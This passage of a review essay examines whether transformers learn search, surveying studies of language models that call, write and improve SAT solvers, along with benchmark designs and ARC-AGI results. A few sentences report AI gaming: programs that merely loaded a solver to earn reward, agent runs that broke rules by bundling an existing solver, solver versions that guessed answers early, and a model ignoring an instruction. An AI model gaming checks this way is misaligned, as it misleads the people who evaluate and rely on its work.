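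To find out how the transformer worked, the researchers changed parts of the input and individual attention links and measured the effect on the answer. The transformer tracked which points could be reached from each point. Each layer joined known stretches of path, so the distance covered could grow exponentially with the number of layers. The transformer had learned in training to save layers by joining chains in pairs.

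A transformer trained on graph problems that required searching up to 12 steps ahead could also solve ones that required 13 or 14, but no more. As the graphs grew, transformers had more trouble learning the task at all, and adding parameters didn't help. Writing out the search in intermediate steps made learning easier, but the transformers still struggled with larger graphs.

Saparov and colleagues conclude that future transformers won't learn to search robustly with standard training. Their evidence supports this for training on examples with single right answers, even with almost unlimited data. The evidence is weaker for reinforcement learning, which they didn't test and which produced the search-like chains of thought in R1. But the difference between their two kinds of graph is a reason to doubt that predicting ordinary text teaches a model to search. If a shortcut works for most examples,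 training does little to push the model beyond it, and most text probably doesn't require a long search to predict.

Training on examples of search can make up for this. Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025), in *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error*, trained a transformer with 42 million parameters on transcripts of Sudoku solutions that included wrong guesses and backtracking. It solved 99% of new puzzles. The same method reached 99% on a version of SAT in which exactly one literal in each clause must be true. The Sudoku search was shallow, since simple rules and one good guess are enough for about 99.8% of random puzzles. Like Pan and colleagues' transformers, though, these models learned by imitating written searches.

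A model trained by imitation can also learn the wrong thing. Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, trained 6-million-parameter transformers on 5,000 solver transcripts. The formulas had 50 variables and about 200 clauses, and all the test formulas were satisfiable. At each step, the transformer either assigned a value to a variable or backtracked. Ordinary software worked out the consequences of each assignment and reported any contradiction.

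Whether to backtrack depends only on the current state of the search, since the way the solver got there can't affect which solutions remain. The transformers learned to rely on the history anyway. When Phua and colleagues presented the same state after two different histories, an ordinary transformer chose the same action only 71% of the time. They then changed the attention mechanism so that the transformer couldn't use earlier steps, which raised the agreement to 100%. The effect on the share of formulas solved was large:

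| Transformer and training data | Given the full history | Given only the current state |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention, full transcripts | 16.5% | 4.8% |
| Earlier steps blocked, full transcripts | 28.9% | 93.4% |
| Ordinary attention, 100,000 separate states | not tested | 93.0% |

The last row shows that an ordinary transformer can learn the decision if its training examples don't include the history. The failure therefore came from what it learned from the transcripts, not from a basic inability. A reasoning model also reads a growing record of its own attempts, and Phua and colleagues suggest it may have the same problem. This would fit Sinha and colleagues' finding that earlier errors in the text led many models to make more.

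The scores near 93% still depend heavily on outside software that worked out consequences. Without it, every model solved almost nothing. The transformers also only had to recognize contradictions that the software had already exposed. Predicting that a branch will fail before any contradiction appears would save much more work, but the researchers' attempts to teach this brought no benefit.

Unreliable predictions from a network can still help a search. *Guiding High-Performance SAT Solvers with Unsat-Core Predictions* (2019) describes a simplified version of NeuroSAT that predicts which variables are involved in a contradiction. The solver MiniSat periodically used its predictions to choose which variables to try first. Each query could take as long as thousands of ordinary solver steps, but MiniSat still solved 10% more problems from the 2018 SAT competition within the time limit. A wrong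 prediction could slow MiniSat down but could not make its answer wrong, because MiniSat still did the search and the logic.

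## Language models that call, write and improve solvers

A programmer with a hard search problem can call a solver, write a new one or improve an existing one. By late 2026 language models had done all three, mostly with less help than Kautz gave GPT-4. These cases matter because the argument from human programmers applies to a model only if it can do the parts of a programmer's job other than carrying out the search.

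### Calling a solver

Whether calling a solver helps depends on the problem. In *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, He and Wang (2025) had GPT-4o answer questions either by reasoning in text or by writing a program. The programs were in Prolog, a logic programming language, or in Python with a library that solves constraints or equations. If a program contained a syntax error, GPT-4o received the error message and could try again, up to ten times. The table gives the best result for each approach.

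| Task | Reasoning in text | Writing a program |
|---|---|---|
| Easy zebra puzzles | 77.9% | 96.8% |
| Hard zebra puzzles | 8.9% | 62.1% |
| School word problems with very large numbers | 69.1% | 78.0% |
| School word problems with a starting number missing | 90.3% | 87.8% |
| Explaining how known facts lead to a conclusion | 81.8% | 27.4% |

Zebra puzzles are like Kautz's three houses, but with up to six houses and six features per house. Solving them takes a lot of backtracking, and their rules are explicit. Programs helped so much that CodeLlama-13B averaged 35% by writing Python, while GPT-4o, a far stronger model, averaged 28% by reasoning in text.

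The last task needs little search but relies on knowledge that the text doesn't state. GPT-4o often failed to put this knowledge into its programs, much as GPT-4 left out the rule that ambassadors come from different countries. The 27.4% may underestimate GPT-4o's ability, because He and Wang gave it no worked example for this task. On the zebra puzzles, one example that turned each sentence of a puzzle into a line of code raised the average score for Python programs from 38% to 72%. Without the example, GPT-4o tended to write programs that worked towards the answer step by step but skipped some steps. It did better when it only stated the constraints and left the reasoning to the library.

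GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later work shows that training can make a model much better at encoding. In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) first trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to imitate 1,260 correct solver programs. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on SAT-Bench, a set of puzzles made by generating random formulas and having a language model turn each clause into a sentence. For each puzzle, Qwen wrote a program that called a solver, read the output, and answered whether all the conditions could hold at once.

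A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost slightly more than 1 point, so guessing lowered the score a little on average. Qwen earned another point if its formula was equivalent to the original, meaning that no assignment satisfied one but not the other. The solver Z3 checked this by searching for such an assignment.

Qwen's accuracy on new puzzles rose from 14% to 97%. The 14% makes the improvement look bigger than it was, because the untrained model gave fewer than a fifth of its answers in the required format. Claude Sonnet 5, which hadn't had this training, scored 93%. Sun and Meel also trained a copy of Qwen to write and run code without rewarding it for using solvers or for correct formulas, and that copy reached 84%.

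After the full training, 94% of Qwen's encodings were equivalent to the original formula. When Sun and Meel left out the reward for equivalence, this fell to 81%, but 91% of the answers were still right. About a tenth of the answers must have been right despite a wrong formula, which can easily happen when the only possible answers are yes and no. A test of delegation that scores only final answers will therefore overestimate how well a model encodes problems. Some of Qwen's programs also just loaded Z3 and printed a message saying so, which earned a small reward for a program that ran.

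The training also raised accuracy from 34% to 60% on Enigmata, a collection of other puzzles such as Sudoku and Minesweeper. The copy trained only to use code reached 48%, so more than half of the gain didn't depend on solvers.

Sun and Meel did part of the programmer's job by telling Qwen what each variable in a SAT-Bench puzzle stood for and, during training, choosing the solver for each puzzle at random. When they let Qwen choose the solver, it picked Z3 more than 99% of the time, with almost no loss of accuracy on SAT-Bench. The puzzles also state every rule, so SAT-RL is good evidence that a small model can learn to translate stated rules accurately, but little evidence about whether it would detect a missing rule.

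### A solver with no human-written code

In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had a language model write a solver. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a coding agent, meaning it could edit files, run programs and react to the results. People gave instructions but wrote none of the code.

The result was an SMT solver for formulas about equality. For example, a formula that requires a = b and f(a) ≠ f(b) can't be satisfied for any function f, because equal inputs give equal outputs. The program treats each equation as a true-or-false variable and uses a SAT solver to find an assignment. It then checks whether the equations can have those truth values together. If they can't, it adds a clause that forbids the combination and runs the SAT solver again.

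With three minutes per problem, Claude's solver solved 7,468 standard benchmark problems, compared with 7,500 for z3 and 7,494 for cvc5, two established solvers. Claude's was slower more often. It finished within a second of the fastest solver on 6,486 problems, while z3 did so on 7,491.

CaDiCaL, a SAT solver written by people, did the search over true and false values. Claude at first ignored an instruction to use CaDiCaL and wrote a rudimentary SAT solver of its own, but it connected CaDiCaL without difficulty after a more explicit instruction. Janota and Olšák also gave Claude a paper describing the algorithm for checking equations. So Claude wrote all the new code but didn't have to devise the main algorithms or write a competitive SAT solver. A human programmer would probably have used an existing SAT solver too.

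Claude made some mistakes that a human expert would be unlikely to make. The first version of its solver couldn't handle "and", "or" and "not" at all, although Claude had correctly described how SMT solvers work. Janota and Olšák fixed this by pointing Claude to the official specification of the language. Much later they noticed that the solver didn't simplify "t = t" to "true". But Claude could usually repair a bug by itself once it had a formula that produced a wrong answer. To find such formulas, Janota and Olšák told it to write a program that generated random formulas and compared its solver's answers with those of an established solver.

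Claude did best on a set of problems that contain a chain of diamonds. In the first diamond, x₁ equals x₂ through either y₁ or z₁. In the second, x₂ equals x₃ through either y₂ or z₂, and so on up to x₁₀₀. The formula also requires x₁ to differ from x₁₀₀, which is impossible because the chain makes them equal. But a solver that considers only equations already in the formula has to rule out every combination of routes, and 99 diamonds have 2^99 combinations, or about 6 × 10^29.

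Janota and Olšák described the problem and asked for a way to simplify such formulas before the search. Claude's method works out what follows from each side of an "or" and keeps whatever follows from both. Both routes through the first diamond imply that x₁ equals x₂, so the solver can add that equation as a fact. After doing the same for the other diamonds, it finds the contradiction immediately. Claude may have seen the technique in training, since researchers had studied these problems for years, but it still had to recognize what would work here.

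Claude had far more trouble with proofs. Janota and Olšák asked for a proof in Lean whenever the solver reported that a formula was unsatisfiable. Lean accepted only 285 of about 4,170 proofs. None of the rest turned out to be wrong, and many failed because Lean ran out of time or hit another limit. But Claude also repeatedly misjudged which steps Lean could fill in automatically, and it succeeded on the diamond problems only after people had written an example proof. Most of the solver's "unsatisfiable" answers therefore have no proof that Lean has accepted, and the evidence for them is that other solvers agree.

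### Improving the best solvers

Solver developers have compared their programs at the SAT Competition since 2002. In 2025, according to the competition, 26 sequential solvers (which use one processor core at a time) competed on 400 formulas. The strongest were the result of decades of work, so improving on them is a much harder test than writing a working solver.

Yu, Liang and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, tried this with a system called SATLUTION (*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, 2025). They gave it the code of five strong solvers from the 2024 competition. In each cycle, one Claude model planned a change and another edited the code. Ordinary software then checked that the new version compiled, that its assignments satisfied the formulas and that its proofs were valid. Versions that passed were run on the competition's 400 formulas using 800 computers, and the results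 guided the next cycle.

After 70 cycles, Yu and colleagues ran the best versions on the 2025 formulas, which they had not used earlier in the process. The top three solved 347, 345 and 344 formulas. On the same computers, the winner of the 2025 competition solved 334 and the runner-up 331.

The label "human-designed", which Yu and colleagues give these two, is misleading for the winner, AE-Kissat-MAB. The title of its makers' description mentions collaboration with a large language model. Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, say that AE-Kissat-MAB and SATLUTION both used language models to optimize existing solvers. Yu and colleagues also call AE-Kissat-MAB an "evolved solver" later in their paper.

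The runner-up, a version of Kissat, may still count as human-designed. If so, SATLUTION solved 16 more formulas than the best human-designed entry and 13 more than a rival that had also had help from a language model. The rival's use of a language model makes SATLUTION's victory over human designers less novel, but it strengthens the general case, because two separate teams used language models to improve solvers that experts had refined for years, and one of them won the official competition.

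Both teams started from human work, and much of SATLUTION's early progress came from combining the strengths of the five solvers. Later versions changed how the solver learned clauses and switched between strategies. Together, the changes added more than 10,000 lines of code, and they were too entangled for Yu and colleagues to determine how much each one contributed.

Other attempts had narrower aims. AutoSAT, by Yiwen Sun and colleagues, has a language model rewrite some of the rules of thumb in a clause-learning solver. The resulting solver beat the older MiniSat on 12 of 19 sets of formulas, but beat Kissat on only 4. The company Sakana AI, whose team entered a programming contest in 2025, used language models to improve an encoding without changing the solver. The new encoding made the team's program up to ten times faster, and the team used ideas from it in their later work. Encoding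 is one of the jobs a programmer can't leave to a solver, so this case is closer to the argument from human programmers than speeding up Kissat is.

SATLUTION also makes it harder to separate learned prediction from search. It generates candidates, tests them and builds on the ones that pass, which is what Newell and Simon meant by heuristic search. People designed that loop, and the language models supplied the candidates. The models' knowledge made the search feasible, since 70 random edits to a large program would almost certainly have achieved nothing.

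### A new solver for each family of problems

Green and colleagues went further and had a language model write hundreds of solvers, each for a single kind of problem. They used a public database of 31,809 formulas from past competitions, sorted into 189 families. A family might contain formulas about coloring graphs, checking multiplier circuits or packing rectangles into a strip.

For each family, GPT-5.6 Sol received 80% of the formulas and up to two hours of working time. It could submit ten versions for testing on those formulas. Green and colleagues kept back the other 20% to test the solvers on formulas the agent hadn't been given. A run took an hour and a half and cost $37 on average.

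They compared each specialist with whichever of four recent competition winners had done best on that family's training formulas. The score was the average running time, with a penalty of 20 minutes for every formula a solver failed to solve within 10 minutes. The specialists' scores were 12 times better on average, or 5 times better if the time needed to check the answers counted too. (These are geometric means, in which a family where the specialist is ten times better cancels out one where it is ten times worse.)

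The average combines very different results. On one family of formulas about parity, the specialist's score was about 323,000 times better, but the specialists lost on 68 of the 189 families. In the "agile" family, for example, the best general solver solved 499 of the 520 held-out formulas, while the three specialists solved 341, 166 and 98.

The fivefold improvement cost about $111 per family, because Green and colleagues ran three agents on each family at $37 per run, one for each of three proof formats, and used the solver that did best in training. A single run improved the score by a factor of 4.4 on average. Even the agents' first submissions, after 28 minutes and $11 of work, were 1.7 times better than the general solvers, so the results didn't depend entirely on repeated testing.

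Using the specialists in real software was harder. Green and colleagues built specialist solvers for five programs that rely on satisfiability or related methods, such as tools for verifying code and for choosing compatible software packages. On new tasks, the specialists beat the existing tools in two of the five cases, both of which involved checking that two circuits compute the same thing. In one of those two, the specialist handled only 8 of the 16 new tasks, while the existing tool completed all 16, and the reported speed-up covers only those 8.

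Green and colleagues also combined more than a hundred early specialists into one general solver, which they say won the "SAT track" at the 2026 SAT Competition. This probably refers to the ranking on satisfiable formulas, since the competition also ranks solvers separately on satisfiable and unsatisfiable ones. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report from a research group in Karlsruhe, lists satsuma-iter+kissat as the overall winner of the main sequential track, with 276 formulas solved, and Green and colleagues' paper lists the same winner. The rules in SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* put AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers in separate categories and exclude them from the regular prizes.

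### How the rook solver works

The specialist for a family of rook-placement problems shows where the largest improvements come from. In one such problem, the board has three rows and four columns, every column must contain a rook, and no two rooks may share a row. This is impossible because the four columns need four rooks, and only three can fit without sharing a row.

The formula for this problem has a variable for each of the 12 squares, which is true if the square holds a rook. For each column, a clause requires at least one of its three squares to hold a rook. For each pair of squares in the same row, another clause prevents both from holding one. This gives 4 clauses for the columns and 18 for the rows.

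A general solver receives these 22 clauses as numbered variables, with no mention of rooks or rows. It in effect places a rook on one square, follows the consequences until it reaches a contradiction, and goes back. This is quick for three rows, but theorists have proved that on formulas of this kind, the number of steps clause learning needs by itself grows exponentially with the number of rows.

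A specialist can recover the board from the clauses. If every pair in a group of variables appears in a "not both" clause, the group is a row. If a clause requires at least one of several variables to be true, those variables form a column. After checking that the whole formula fits this pattern, the specialist only has to count the rows and columns. If there are more columns than rows, the formula is unsatisfiable.

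The specialist must then write a proof that an independent checker accepts. Some proof formats allow arithmetic, which makes this easy. The column clauses require at least four rooks on the board, and the row clauses allow at most three. Adding them up gives a contradiction, and the same method works for a board of any size.

This is the same kind of shortcut as in Newell and Simon's domino puzzle. Translating a problem into clauses can hide the representation that makes it easy, and the specialist recovers that representation.

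An experiment with different encodings supports this explanation. General solvers usually do better with compact encodings, which experts have spent years developing. But on problems about assigning pigeons to holes with limited room, the simplest and longest encoding produced the best specialist solver and was among the worst for general solvers. Green and colleagues suggest that a simple encoding makes the original problem easier to recognize.

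Most specialists used some structure of this kind. About 61% of them built solutions or proofs directly from it, though many also had clause learning as a fallback. Nearly all checked whether a formula fit the expected pattern and returned "unknown" if it didn't. Each specialist is therefore extremely narrow, but the model that wrote hundreds of them from almost the same prompt is general.

### The methods were in the training data

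Skeptics can object that the models only reused what people had already discovered. Green and colleagues largely agree about their own case. They found no new algorithms in the specialists, and found that the agents had drawn on the published literature and implemented known methods efficiently. SATLUTION began with five human-written solvers, and Claude had a paper to follow when it wrote the SMT solver.

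Most programmers also use methods that they learned from others. Someone who recognizes that a formula is really about rooks, remembers the counting argument and writes a correct program has done good work, even though the argument is centuries old. The specialists also weren't just storing answers, which weakens the objection. They did almost as well on the held-out formulas as on those the agents had received.

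The held-out formulas come from a public database, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have seen them, or papers about them, during training. The prompt also included the name of each family, and names like "coloring-clique" and "binary-tree-parity" reveal a lot about the hidden problem. Human solver developers usually know where their formulas come from too, but a test of how well a model recovers hidden structure should leave the names out.

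The objection is more serious when the comparison is with humanity as a whole, because people invented clause learning, while models had it in their training data. These solvers don't show whether a model could have invented it.

### People set the goals and the feedback

In all these cases, people decided what to build and how to measure success. Yu and colleagues gave SATLUTION rules on how solvers work, which shortcuts to avoid and how to test each version. In a 20-cycle trial without these rules, three quarters of the versions went wrong: 7 failed and 8 more performed much worse. Some stopped early and reported, as a guess, that a formula was satisfiable. Over the full 70 cycles with the rules, 24 versions, about a third, crashed, failed the checks or performed much worse.

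In their prompt, Green and colleagues gave the agents the central idea of working out how a family's formulas had been encoded, recovering the original problem and solving it directly. With an earlier prompt, the agents had more often tried to write general solvers. The agents found the rooks, but Green and colleagues had told them to look for something of that kind.

Human programmers also work under instructions. An employer sets the goal, a senior colleague suggests an approach, and tests catch mistakes. Few people would deny that a programmer who improves a solver under those conditions is using intelligence. The guidance in Green and colleagues' study was also fairly limited. The prompt was the same for every family except for the name and the proof-format instructions, and nobody helped during a run. Janota and Olšák had to intervene much more often.

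The objection has force on one point. The programmer in the original argument starts with a scheduling problem and realizes that a SAT solver would help. In these studies, people had already decided that the problem needed a solver or a program, so the models had to encode, build and test, but rarely had to recognize that satisfiability was relevant.

### The results were easy to check

SAT is unusually well suited to code written by unreliable models, because a program can check both satisfying assignments and proofs of unsatisfiability. Green and colleagues therefore don't need to trust the code their agents write, and they say their approach suits only problems whose results can be checked efficiently. Where success is harder to measure, a model could produce a fast program that is often wrong without anyone noticing.

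People benefit from the same checks. The SAT Competition requires every solver in its main track, whoever wrote it, to provide certificates for both satisfiable and unsatisfiable answers, because expert programmers make mistakes too. Models also sometimes cheat on tests, as people do. Green and colleagues found in an audit that 7 of their study's 567 runs had broken the rules, for instance by including an existing solver in the submission, and they repeated those runs.

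However, checking the solver's answer doesn't show whether the formula represents the right problem. Sun and Meel could reward Qwen for correct encodings only because they already had the correct formulas. Someone who brings a new scheduling problem to a programmer doesn't have one, so the programmer has to compare the result with the original request, ask about anything unclear, and notice when a schedule satisfies every written rule but has a nurse working two shifts at once. Neither the competition results nor the benchmark scores for these solvers measure how well a model does these things.

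## Benchmarks that could tell the two views apart

A model that solves a puzzle by calling a solver may have done most of a programmer's job or almost none of it, and the final score rarely shows which. A benchmark that could help settle the dispute has to score the parts of the job separately and include tasks on which the two sides expect different results.

### What each side should expect

Suppose a benchmark gives a model a puzzle with newly invented rules. People who think engineers must build in search and logic should expect the model to be unable to search for a solution, even when the puzzle is small enough for a person to solve on paper, or to write a program that does the search. They should expect a finished solver to help a great deal, because it supplies the search and logic the model lacks. They should also expect training on this puzzle to help little with the next one.

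People who think learned prediction is enough should expect a well-trained model to pick up a problem's rules from a description, search small versions of the problem in its chain of thought, and write a program to solve large ones. Without tools, the model should fail only at sizes where people also fail.

The two sides mostly expect the same results on SAT as researchers usually test it. Both expect a model without tools to fail on a random formula with 300 variables in the hard region, and to succeed when given a finished formula and a solver. Success on small formulas also does little to settle the question, because DPLL is in the textbooks and a critic can say that the model had plenty of examples. The Tower of Hanoi has the same problem, and one slip can also spoil a long solution.

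*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* argues for giving SAT scores more weight. If a system solves scheduling problems by translating them into formulas, deciding the formulas and translating back, it can't do better on the schedules than on the formulas. That holds for such a system, but a poor SAT score needn't limit one that notices structure. For example, someone can see that four rooks can't fit into three rows if no two may share a row, without working through the 22 clauses that encode the problem.

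### The same problems under four conditions

A more informative test would give a system the same problems, described in words, under four conditions:

- **No written working.** The system has to answer at once.
- **Written working.** It can write a long chain of thought but can't run anything.
- **Plain programming.** It can write and run programs in a language that has no solver libraries, with no internet access.
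- **Ready-made solver.** It can also call a SAT solver.

The scores below are invented to show how three imaginary systems might do on 100 small problems, which a careful person could solve on paper, and 100 large ones, which need a program. The problems come in matched pairs, and a system must get both problems in a pair right and give a valid solution where there is one.

| Illustrative scores (%) | Pure front end | Tool builder | Internal searcher |
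|---|---|---|---|
| Small, no written working | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Small, written working | 8 | 20 | 88 |
| Small, plain programming | 12 | 90 | 91 |
| Small, ready-made solver | 92 | 93 | 93 |
| Large, no written working | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large, written working | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large, plain programming | 2 | 78 | 80 |
| Large, ready-made solver | 90 | 91 | 91 |

All three systems would score zero on a benchmark that used only large problems without tools, and they would score within a point of each other on one that supplied a solver. They differ when the tester takes help away. On small problems, the front end loses 80 points without the solver, whereas the tool builder loses 3. The tool builder then loses another 70 when it can't run programs, while the internal searcher loses 3.

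The front end can encode problems but relies on search programs that other people wrote, as critics would expect. The tool builder corresponds to the programmer in the argument from human programmers. The internal searcher would count against the claim that training can't produce search, if nobody had built a search procedure into it.

Low scores need controls, since a system might fail at plain programming because it programs badly rather than because it can't search. To check, the tester can ask for a program of similar length that involves no search, such as one that sorts a timetable. When the system works in writing, the tester can ask it whether a proposed solution obeys the rules. A system that can't tell has misunderstood the problem, so its score is little evidence about search. People should take the test too, under matching conditions. With 100 problems, chance can shift a score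 of 90% by about 6 points either way, so small gaps aren't evidence of a real difference.

A benchmark could also record how much work the model does. A model that really searches should need a longer chain of thought in the hard region. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* asked models to report how many guesses they had made, and the counts mostly stayed low or moved erratically, with no peak in the hard region. Models can make up these counts, so the length of the chain of thought is a better measure.

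### New rules

Any model can write DPLL from memory, so success at plain programming means more when the rules are new. In Blocks World, for example, a player can normally unstack everything and rebuild. A new rule could let a block move only onto a pile no taller than the one it leaves, so that a single block could never go on top of a pair.

To build a tower of A, B and C from four blocks lying on the table, the player has to put B on A, put C on the spare block D, and then move C from D onto B. The usual method of putting B on A and then C directly on B fails at the second step. Four blocks have only 73 arrangements, so a person can list them all and find a route, but ten blocks have about 59 million, so a program has to do the search.

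Nobody has written a solver for this rule, but a general solver could handle it if someone encoded it correctly. A tester could therefore fairly test the model's ability to encode the rule by giving it a ready-made solver, and its ability to build a search by having it write a program without one. With twenty such rules, all written after the model's release, the tester could also find out whether training on ten of them helps with the other ten.

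### Problems that don't look like search

In the studies of models writing solvers, researchers told the models that a solver was wanted. A benchmark can pose a problem without saying so. Sotala (2025), in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs for AGI*, shows how much difference this can make. The models had to slide six named pieces on a three-by-three board into a target position in as few moves as possible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 all made illegal moves, and GPT-4.5 claimed that its 30-move sequence was optimal.

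Sotala then asked Claude how one would solve such puzzles in general. It described a suitable algorithm, and when it received the actual board, it wrote and ran a program that found a solution in 15 moves. So Claude could build the tool but hadn't realized that it should. Readers who tried o1 and o3 reported that both wrote a breadth-first search without the hint. (This method checks every position one move away, then every position two moves away, and so on.)

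The board has 60,480 arrangements, but a reader noticed that you can show 15 moves is the minimum without searching them. The distances of the six pieces from their targets add up to 15, so no shorter solution can exist. A test of search that uses such puzzles should either count this kind of insight as a success or use boards on which it doesn't work.

### A correct answer to the wrong question

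It is hard to test whether a system checks a solver's answers if the solver always receives the right formula. A tester could instead leave out a rule, such as the rule in a hospital rota that a nurse can't be on two wards at once. The solver could then return a rota that satisfies the formula but puts one nurse on two wards on Monday night. The system would have to notice the error, find and add the missing rule, and run the solver again.

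Some of the encodings must be correct, or a system could score full marks by objecting to all of them. The tester should also include cases where the formula is missing a rule but the rota happens to satisfy the request anyway. Checking the rota won't reveal the missing rule in these cases, so the system has to read the formula.

Stating the problem formally can be harder than solving it. If a café owner asks for a rota that is "fair to the students", someone has to decide what that means, perhaps by asking which students have exams. Unlike Sun and Meel, a tester could let the system choose its own variables and then run its program on a mix of acceptable and unacceptable rotas. A good encoding accepts exactly the ones the owner finds acceptable.

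### ARC-AGI and its founders' case

ARC-AGI is the best-known benchmark made of unfamiliar tasks. In its first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of colored grids. The test taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that each task has its own rule and assumes only what small children know about things like objects and counting. At least two ordinary people solved each task in the second version, ARC-AGI-2.

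Knoop and Chollet, who founded the competition built around ARC-AGI, argued for combining learned prediction with explicit search. *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (2024) describes each task as a search for a program that maps one grid to the other. The search can work from very few examples, but the number of possible programs grows very quickly with their length. Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each task, checked them against the examples and scored 43%. Knoop estimated that beating the benchmark this way would take over 100 million programs per task, and argued that brute force on that scale wouldn't be intelligence.

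People look at a task and think of a couple of candidate solutions. Chollet compares this to chess, where intuition picks out a few moves and the player calculates only those. In this view, a neural network should supply the intuition and explicit search should do the calculating. Chollet thought that deep learning alone had an intrinsic limit and couldn't handle even slight novelty.

The first half of that case has held up well. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several agents write and test programs for each task, and another agent revises the results. This is close to the founders' method, except that a language model does both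 the proposing and the programming.

Explicit search without a neural network solves far fewer tasks. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger report that their purely symbolic system solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for less than a hundredth of a cent each. Combined with the neural system that won in 2025, it reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. So search added something, but most of the progress since 2025 has come from systems with stronger language models.

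### The games of ARC-AGI-3

In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the test taker plays games without being told the rules or the goal. The Decoder reported at the launch that every leading model scored below 1%. A score of 100% means completing every level with no more actions than a human baseline. By December, the results depended heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and carries out its moves:

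| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

The first row comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the others from Faisal. With the standard harness, a model can carry forward notes it selects. The adapter preserves its reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. Neither feature is a search procedure, so the gap of about 30 to 48 points shows how much a model's score can drop when its earlier reasoning is not preserved. The lower scores reflect the harness rather than a limit on the model's ability to reason.

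ARC Prize also observed that GPT-6 Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is hard to reconcile with Chollet's claim that deep learning couldn't adapt to novelty. Newell and Simon might have seen this as support for their view, since the model built and manipulated symbols, but it apparently learned to do so in training.

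GPT-5.6 Sol's results come closest to a comparison across conditions. It scored 13.33% on the public games with the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of preserving its reasoning and condensing its history. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had Sol write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan. Sol then scored 95.35%, though they reran the games with low scores at a higher setting and kept the better result. Sol could evidently build the tool it needed, but Zeng and colleagues had told it what kind of tool to build.

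ARC-AGI has several of the features above. The rules are new, the system isn't told that it faces a search problem, and stating the rule is the hard part. It is weaker as a test of search, because a player who has understood a game may need only a short plan. It also doesn't test whether a system notices a bad encoding when no result contradicts it, since a wrong theory of a game soon leads to a wrong prediction. Entries differ in models, tools and computing budgets at once, so the leaderboard can't show which of these explains a difference in scores.

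### Esoteric programming languages

Some programming languages exist mainly as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. Befunge-98 programs run in any direction across a grid. Both can express any algorithm, so a problem that is easy in Python can still be solved in either language, but the solution can't be written in the usual way.

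In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) gave models the full rules of Brainfuck with worked examples. OpenAI's o1 could usually print a two-letter word but sorted five items correctly only 1% of the time, and the other models never sorted them correctly. Han and colleagues blamed training on next-token prediction, which they think rewards superficial patterns, and proposed using reinforcement learning from the start of training. They take a third position, that the ability to reason is learned but text prediction is a bad way to learn it.

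*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses 80 standard programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python and between 0% and 11% in esoteric languages. In Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 solved 2 problems when it had to answer directly, and 5 when it could see the result of running its program and revise the program up to five times.

In a follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave agents a workspace where they could edit files and run code as often as they liked. GPT-5.4 now solved 79 of the 80 Brainfuck problems. It and Claude Opus 4.6 often wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code, which let them name memory cells and reuse pieces that worked. In one case, Opus wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program by hand and failed, then generated a 24,500-character one that passed.

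Sharma and colleagues then changed what the agents could use, which makes this the nearest existing experiment to the four-condition design:

| Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80 | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must write Brainfuck directly | 29 | 27 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Free to choose a method | 79 | 64 | 12 | 5 | 4 |
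| Also given written advice | not tested | not tested | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| Also given a ready-made library | not tested | not tested | 64 | 53 | 7 |

The library contained functions for jobs like arithmetic and printing numbers, but no solutions. GPT-5.4 and Opus look like the tool builder in the invented example. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini look more like the front end, since they did well only with a tool someone else had built. Telling them to build one didn't help, so they lacked the ability to make it work. Haiku could hardly even use the library.

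The six agents in the study, including Kimi K2.5, scored within 7 points of each other on a popular test of ordinary programming but as much as 88 points apart on the esoteric languages. A benchmark of familiar tasks can hide the difference that the argument from human programmers depends on.

The problems involve little exhaustive search. They include sorting and finding common divisors, and a program that generates Brainfuck is a small compiler rather than a solver. A tester could instead ask for a Befunge program that solves the modified Blocks World. This would be worth doing soon because GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% over four languages, so the current problems can no longer distinguish the best agents from one another.

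### Planning problems with renamed actions

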